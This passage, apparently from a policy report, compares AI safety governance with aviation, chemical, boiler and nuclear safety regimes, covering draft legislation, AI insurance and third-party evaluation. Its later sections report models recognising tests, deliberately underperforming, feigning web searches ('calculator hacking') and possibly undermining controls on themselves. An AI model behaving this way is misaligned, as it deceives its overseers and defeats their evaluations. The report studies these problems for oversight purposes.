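
The main plan before American legislators is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, and it would override state laws on frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the Mythos model's cybersecurity abilities, from Anthropic, had motivated her to support the bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September and proposed a ban on superintelligence.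 The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked their proposal as government control of advanced computing.

Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators who assess them, as long as the payment did not depend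 on the results.

Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and finds it much weaker:

- Evaluators would need no licence and would certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm to the developer.
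- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research. The second objection seems the most serious. In aviation, the manufacturer of TCAS had to satisfy the FAA before an airline could rely on the equipment. The draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which usually knows less about the model than the developer does.

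Sacks and the safety advocates both think Anthropic wrote the draft in its own interest, although he considers it too strict and they consider it too weak. Both could be right, since a rule can burden a start-up but change little at a company that already does most of what it requires.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation based on five principles:

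- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, test every frontier model.
- Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government controls the pace of frontier development, so that a model's safety keeps up with its abilities.

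The outline answers several of the objections to the October draft. Testers would need a licence, and the government could block both releases and internal use through an administrative process. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. But the outline is still only an essay, and the October draft shows how much can depend on a bill's wording.

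Lifland supports the assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, but doubts that the plan would slow development enough. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain. The group favours a longer wait and an international agreement.

None of this is law. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft when Hashim wrote about it in October, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. In 1987 and 1990, Congress could work from proposals that the FAA and OSHA had published. For AI, a company that the law would regulate has done much of the detailed drafting. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the legal position could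 change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although the White House may be unenthusiastic about a bill.

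## Did insurers drive the changes?

Insurers helped write the safety rules for steam boilers and buildings. Their role in TCAS, CRM, HAZOP and PSM is largely unexamined, although the dates rule out some kinds of influence. In AI, many large insurers have been securing the right to withdraw cover, while a few specialist insurers offer it only to customers who meet safety requirements.

### How an insurer spreads a practice

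An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers' equipment, charge less to those that take a precaution, or make the precaution a condition of cover.

The grain mills from the first section show how a discount works. Suppose a fire would cost a mill $2 million, and a sensor cuts the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected cost falls from $40,000 a year to $20,000. It can give the mill a discount of $15,000 a year and still gain $5,000, and a sensor that costs $30,000 pays for itself in two years. This doesn't require a new law, but the insurer has to know roughly how much the sensor helps and be able to check that the mill keeps it switched on.

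Insurers have the most power when they refuse cover to customers who can't operate without it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Shipowners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

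### Boilers and fires

In the 19th century, many American factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. By the company's own account, the insurance gave owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and guaranteed the quality of the inspection, since a careless one could cost the insurer money.

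The company then wrote standards for boilers. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, dates the standards to 1888 and their adoption by the American Boiler Manufacturers Association to 1889. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee, which included an insurance engineer, to write a national code.

| Milestone | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | 1866 | Insurer combines cover with inspection |
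| Industry guidance | 1889 | Boiler makers adopt the insurer's standards |
| Mandate adopted | 1908 | Massachusetts publishes its boiler laws |
| Consensus standard | 1915 | ASME publishes national rules |

An explosion that killed 58 people and injured 117 prompted the Massachusetts law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. The insurer's standards were about 20 years old by then. Most states later wrote the ASME code into their own laws. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes opposition to the code from manufacturers who objected to limits on steam pressure and railroad managers who wanted different inspection rules.

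Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014) reports that ASME recognised the insurer as an original contributor to the code. That recognition is better evidence than the company's own history. It is harder to say how many explosions the inspections prevented, because steel was replacing wrought iron in boilers during the same period.

Fire insurers influenced safety practices for even longer. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer in Philadelphia. It was owned by the people it insured and encouraged them to build in brick. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, uses this insurer as a model for AI. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

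Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write model safety codes. CSIS notes that state and local governments almost always adopt these codes into law. Insurers also grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly, so residents of a town that neglects inspections can pay more for insurance.

### Insurers in the four main cases

CSIS asserts that aviation's daily discipline comes more from insurers' conditions than from statutes, but gives no evidence about TCAS or CRM. Underwriters' files, such as policy conditions, premium schedules and survey reports, could show whether insurers drove these changes. The histories in the earlier sections rely mainly on regulators, investigators and engineers, who had little reason to record what insurers asked for, so the absence of insurers from those histories is weak evidence that they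 did nothing.

Congress required TCAS in 1987, before any airline could buy a finished unit, so insurers can't have spread it beforehand by making it a condition of insurance. They could still have lobbied for the law, or rewarded airlines that installed the equipment well before the 1993 deadline.

Charter flying provides some evidence that insurers were not decisive in the spread of CRM. Very few charter operators taught CRM before the FAA required it. If aviation insurers had generally insisted on it, many more would have done so. Many large airlines, however, adopted CRM early, and their insurers may have encouraged them.

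Property insurers survey chemical plants, and a surveyor could have asked for a HAZOP. ICI had its own financial reasons to develop the method, so insurers more plausibly influenced the companies that copied it later, though this is unconfirmed.

When OSHA wrote its PSM rule, no industry fully complied with what it proposed, so insurers had not made the whole package a general condition of cover. Liability insurers may still have pressed chemical companies to adopt parts of it after Bhopal. Insurers were also indirectly connected to the rule, because one of the lists OSHA used to choose its chemicals came from the National Fire Protection Association, which fire underwriters had founded.

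### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private companies can insure a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they happen at random, how large the largest could be, how large the average is, how often they occur, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern whether the insurer can charge enough and offer high enough limits. The last two concern whether the cover is legal and consistent with public policy.

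The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI and found the most serious problems with maximum loss, average loss and hidden information. CSIS reports the same three problems in its main discussion, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. Insurers lack good data on both.

The shortage of data makes it hard to set a price for AI insurance. CSIS lists four cases in which AI produced false content or led to a copyright dispute. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong information, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake fraud, a company is claiming $110 million from Google for defamation, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The four amounts average about $409 million, but only $45 million without Anthropic's settlement, so a single case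 changes the average ninefold. If an insurer had records of 10,000 warehouse fires, one more loss would usually have little effect on the average.

The maximum loss is a problem because one fault can affect every customer of a widely used model. The Geneva Association also warns that a malfunction in a setting such as healthcare could cause widespread harm and losses greater than insurers can pay.

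Hidden information exposes insurers to moral hazard and adverse selection, which may also have weakened Responsible Care. Adverse selection can make a policy unprofitable even when its price looks fair. Suppose half of an insurer's potential customers have expected losses of $10,000 a year and half have expected losses of $50,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone the average, $30,000, the lower-risk half may decide not to buy. The insurer then loses an average of $20,000 a year on each remaining customer.

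Underwriters could reduce both problems by checking how a business uses AI, but few of them do this well. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, in which respondents mostly relied on opinion because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI.

### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurers can normally cope with large numbers of losses because the losses don't all happen at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The table compares the outcomes if their risks are independent with the outcomes if they all depend on the same AI model and lose money only if it fails.

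| | Separate risks | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Typical year | $70–130 million | Nothing |
| Bad year | Over $200 million, less than once in 600 years | $10 billion, about once in 100 years |

An insurer could charge 1,000 businesses $120,000 each, collecting $120 million a year, and keep another $100 million in reserve. If the businesses' risks were separate, it could almost always pay their claims. If they all used the same model, it would need 83 years of premiums to pay for a failure that might come in the first year. Adding another 1,000 customers would make total claims more predictable if the risks were separate, but would double the loss from a failure of the shared model.

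Real businesses use several models and set them up differently, so their risks fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still singles out dependence on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers. AIUC and its co-authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, imagined a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and compares it with the more than $40 billion in insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. After those attacks, many insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the cost.

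### The exclusions of 2026

Most business policies were written before generative AI became common, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. That is starting to change. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers (and is unrelated to the international standards body ISO), published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025 that took effect in January 2026.

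The broadest version removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who used AI for one cost estimate. If that estimate contributed to a later claim, the exclusion could apply even though people did the rest of the job. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone might be enough to trigger the exclusion.

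According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Rosanes reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force.

These figures count permissions to use exclusions, not customers who have lost cover. One insurer can file in dozens of states, and it doesn't have to use an exclusion that a state has approved. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that in July an executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms.

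By November, Lucas (2026) had reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. A month earlier, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought AI insurance. Many have still lost AI cover they already had. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money.

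### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

Some insurers see a business opportunity in the same risks. Munich Re's product pays when a model performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla covers errors and hallucinations up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC later extended this cover to intellectual property policies, following its competitor Beazley. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but that much of the risk still spans older types of policy.

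AIUC's approach is the closest to the boiler insurer's. Before AIUC covers an AI agent, it requires certification against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of agents. Outside testers repeat their evaluations every quarter. Frequent tests make sense because a developer can change an agent much more easily than a factory can change its boiler. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

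AIUC earns money when customers want its certificate and insurance, so it has some reason to make the standard easy to meet. But it also has to pay claims, which is a reason to be strict. Comparing claims from certified and uncertified agents would show whether the standard works, but the market is too new to have produced much claims data.

Elsewhere, safety conditions are less developed. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI, but in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an insurance trainer said he couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion across the industry.

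### Businesses that use AI and companies that build it

Most of this market serves businesses that use AI. Frontier developers, by contrast, already face legal claims larger than the cover they can buy. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS reports that the company agreed to pay it from its own funds.

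Contracts move much of the remaining risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for certain intellectual property claims. A business that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million because of the model can therefore recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. It needs its own insurance for the rest, and that policy may exclude AI.

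Neither type of cover is designed for the disasters that frontier safety frameworks address. California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than three times OpenAI's reported cover. A pandemic started with an AI model's help could cost far more than $1 billion.

Developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered this. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it doesn't bring in an outside insurer with its own money at risk, so it probably does little to improve safety.

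### Could insurers regulate AI faster than governments?

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI use. Insurers' AI exclusions took effect six months after publication, and a year after publication more than 2,000 filing records were in force. None of the safety practices in the older industries spread nearly as fast. But exclusions contain no guidance on using AI more safely, and a business can carry on uninsured.

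The argument that insurers could set useful conditions relies heavily on the example of cybersecurity. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed mainly narrow laws. Meanwhile, insurers sent customers long questionnaires about their safeguards and charged some of them less. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits insurers' requirements with improving security across industry.

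CSIS also cites an opposing 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers largely failed as regulators. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance attackers by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS largely accepts this account and argues that AI insurers need better ways to check their customers. It therefore supports licensed independent verifiers. The nonprofit Fathom developed that idea and paid for the CSIS report. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, longer than the 16 years between NASA's first CRM workshop and the FAA's rule.

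Two other insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, are more optimistic. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. Such a market is plausible for ordinary business losses, which will become easier to price as claims accumulate.

Weak liability is a bigger obstacle, because a liability insurer has reason to prevent only the harm its customer might have to pay for. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new AI rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay. In 2025, the European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. If courts decide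 that developers rarely owe anything, the developers' insurers will have little reason to demand better safeguards.

Limits on cover create a similar problem for catastrophes. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $50 million or $50 billion. It has a financial reason to make the disaster less likely, but none to stop it from growing beyond the limit. Private insurers may well improve how businesses use AI agents, but they are unlikely to control the worst risks from frontier models without help from the law.

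### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

Nuclear power provides the usual model for that help. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers would not take on the full risk of commercial reactors. Operators must buy the maximum private insurance available, which insurers supply through a pool. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute, even those whose plants were not involved. The law also caps the industry's liability, and the federal government backs both the private insurance and the operators' contributions.

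This arrangement gives operators a reason to watch one another. Reddy argues that the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, emerged partly because operators realised that another company's negligence could cost them money. The insurers' pool also employed engineers to prevent losses.

The AIUC report outlines a version for AI, with about $500 million of private insurance followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Suppose the fund could raise $20 billion from ten developers and an accident cost $30 billion. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million, each developer would owe $2 billion, and the government would have to decide how much of the remaining $9.5 billion to pay. A developer that could owe $2 billion for a competitor's accident would have good reason to ask about that competitor's safeguards.

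*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar system in which liability insurance would be compulsory for frontier developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two AIUC colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that developers form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. A third option is the catastrophe bond, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover.

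AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory liability insurance modeled on car insurance. American car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicle safety, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes. But the institute dates from 1959, 32 years after Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory.

An insurance mandate would add little outside scrutiny if developers could satisfy it with captives, which are insurers they own themselves. A cap on liability also leaves some of the danger with the public. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the nuclear cap doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The AIUC report warns that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. That problem would be smaller if the government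 covered only losses above the industry's share, because developers would pay first.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about 100 commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. This is a strong objection to using the nuclear model for everyone who deploys AI, but a weaker one for frontier developers, since only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks and a regulator could easily identify them.

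The law would also have to define which events trigger the backstop. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They did not settle until January 2024. A dispute over whether an AI model caused a disaster could take just as long, which might delay compensation for victims.

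CSIS proposes collecting data on AI incidents first, so that Congress could judge how large a backstop should be before setting one up. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests having insurers price hypothetical AI catastrophes, as the federal government already requires them to do for terrorist attacks. This could start sooner, although insurers' estimates would probably differ widely for disasters that have never happened.

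## What else did those industries have that AI lacks?

Pressure from accidents, regulators or insurers does little good unless there is a sound practice to adopt. The older industries had, to varying degrees, an agreed measure of failure, remedies that engineers had tested, designs that changed slowly, trained people who moved between firms, and checks by outsiders. Most of these were in place for the collision-avoidance system TCAS, but few were for crew resource management (CRM), which the FAA made compulsory anyway. A practice can therefore become mandatory without these conditions, but the industry will struggle to find out whether the mandate works.

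### An agreed measure of failure

Engineers who work on collision avoidance agree on what counts as a near mid-air collision, and they all use the risk ratio to compare systems. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) estimated that 3.60% of the original risk remained with TCAS and 1.48% with an early version of its successor, ACAS X. It separated the near collisions that the equipment failed to prevent from those it caused, because a system with a good overall figure could still steer safe aircraft into danger.

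Process safety never had such a precise measure. OSHA left numerical risk limits out of its PSM rule, so an inspector and a plant manager could disagree about how high a risk of explosion was acceptable. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies do commonly define acceptable risk in aviation, nuclear energy, food and pharmaceuticals, and that developers must show their products are suitably safe.

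California law defines an AI catastrophe by thresholds for casualties and damage, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to causing one. Investigators can apply the thresholds after a disaster by counting the losses, but testers can't use them to decide which of a model's answers are failures.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a count of harmful answers depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the testing procedure as well as the model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about dangerous pathogens, of which two are complete instructions and 30 are partly useful. A laboratory that counts only the complete instructions could report a failure rate of 0.2%, while one that also counts the partly useful answers could report 3.2%.

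### A remedy tested before it was required

Engineers tested TCAS for years before Congress required it, and they have tested later changes heavily. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) analysed about 8.4 million simulated encounters, which the FAA had designed to be unusually difficult. When one pilot ignored the instructions, the new software prevented 648 near collisions that the old version had allowed and caused 40 new ones. Early tests had shown that one part of the change made matters worse when both pilots obeyed, so the designers withdrew that part before release.

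By contrast, the FAA required crew resource management (CRM) without good evidence that it reduced accidents. The evidence for AI safeguards is probably somewhere in between. Developers test their filters and models, but a test that finds no problems is much weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common faults.

Kaur calculated how much less a clean test reveals when harmful answers are rarer. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate, then runs the 520 prompts in the public benchmark AdvBench and sees none. If the higher rate is one in 100, the chance that it is the true rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, the chance falls only to 44%, and at one in 100,000 it barely changes. When the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers don't halve the odds that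 it is the true one.

Benchmarks are still useful. Kaur argues that existing ones are large enough for common harms, and that finding no failures in those tests can be stronger evidence than finding a single one. But the frameworks are mostly about catastrophes.

### Replaying real encounters

The developers of ACAS X could check each draft against real events. Holland and colleagues had records of more than 100,000 TCAS encounters from normal flying in 21 busy areas around airports. They simulated each encounter with both ACAS X and TCAS and compared the alerts. The first three drafts gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt pilots and controllers the most. After six more drafts, ACAS X gave 28% fewer of these instructions than TCAS.

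Actual near collisions are too rare to supply enough cases, so the team estimated the risk ratio from millions of encounters generated by a model based on nine months of radar records. Aerospace America reports that ACAS X was eventually tested on 180,000 recorded encounters and millions of simulated ones.

AI developers have no comparable agreed set of events for catastrophic AI behaviour. They have no records of 100,000 models helping to start pandemics, and they haven't agreed which less serious events to use as proxies.

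OpenAI has tried replaying past conversations to predict more ordinary misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After the new model was released, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to see whether their forecasts were right. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

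When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the real service. Engineers may be able to remove these differences.

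Replaying a conversation is also harder than replaying a flight. If new software sends an aircraft along a different path, a computer can calculate where it goes. If a new model gives a different answer, nobody knows what the user would have typed next, so OpenAI tested only one reply in each conversation. Agents' work is even harder to replay because they change files and websites as they go. The researchers had another model simulate the outside world, using the original files and records of past actions. Shown a real run and a simulated one, a third model misidentified them 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

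Even a perfect replay would miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A developer that replayed one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to replay about 30 million.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The collision-avoidance system TCAS performs the same calculation in a simulator as in the air, but a language model may behave differently if it infers that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

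A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models deliberately underperformed, and warns that benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict real-world behaviour. Replayed conversations reduce the problem because they look like real use. On three measures of whether the model had noticed a test, OpenAI's replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

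Developers can also check whether models say they are being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing how often models say this in safety tests and in real use. It also acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it is unaware of the test.

### Designs that change slowly

TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. This slow pace delayed corrections, but it meant that test results stayed relevant for a long time. Chemical plants change more often, so PSM requires companies to reassess safety before a significant change.

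AI test results can become outdated much faster than those in aviation or the process industries. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model stays the same. A developer might loosen a filter, change the model's hidden instructions or let it use a new tool. The developer may also have tested its main public model while running a riskier version internally.

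OpenAI's replays provide some evidence that this matters. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the instructions and other adjustments may explain part of this variation, but a single test before release would miss the effects of those changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. The proposal resembles PSM's rules on managing change, but it would be much harder to apply to a product that changes every few days, although a computer could do some of the monitoring. Testing methods also need to keep up, but Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

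### A profession that moves between firms

ICI's engineers took HAZOP with them to other organisations. Many of those who led early HAZOP studies had little experience, but by the time OSHA wrote its PSM rule, companies could hire people who had done them elsewhere.

Skill matters at least as much in AI testing. Kaur describes a hypothetical red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, which succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt by this team is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list of prompts, assuming the unsafe model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000. A team that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however impressive its attacks look.

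AI testers do move between organisations. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group mainly wants to make such audits possible, though it also plans some pilot audits.

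These testers lack a recognised qualification. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors. Waiting periods would reduce conflicts of interest but would also slow the movement of skilled people, which helped HAZOP spread.

The shortage of trusted testers has become a political problem too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI disasters. A licence would give companies and officials a way to judge evaluators other than by their associates, though it wouldn't end the argument.

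### Outside verification

The FAA had to certify TCAS, whereas OSHA let companies audit their own PSM programmes. Aviation has sometimes relied too much on self-checking as well. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

A January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing is the most detailed plan for outside verification of AI. It defines such auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, with access to confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, internal use of models and decision-making. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

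The proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Already piloted |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Internal documents, samples of training records, and staff across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
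| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and anything else that causes concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough about the systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Auditors at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that is lying. Brundage and colleagues also cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings, because auditors who depended on a few large clients missed the accounting scandals at both companies. AI auditors will find such dependence hard to avoid because they have so few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for a separate body to supervise the auditors.

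In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only the access ordinary users had. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this, which is that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, so testing only the finished version is too late.

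On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first pilots of embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They have the right to explain publicly what limited their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

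The pilot gives evaluators less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concerns that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

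Others have proposed firmer terms. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the companies they assess or accepting payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit is far less than that, though it is more access than most outsiders had a year earlier.

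### AI's advantages

AI also has some advantages over the older industries. Inspectors would have only about a dozen frontier developers to visit, and those developers can correct their models centrally.

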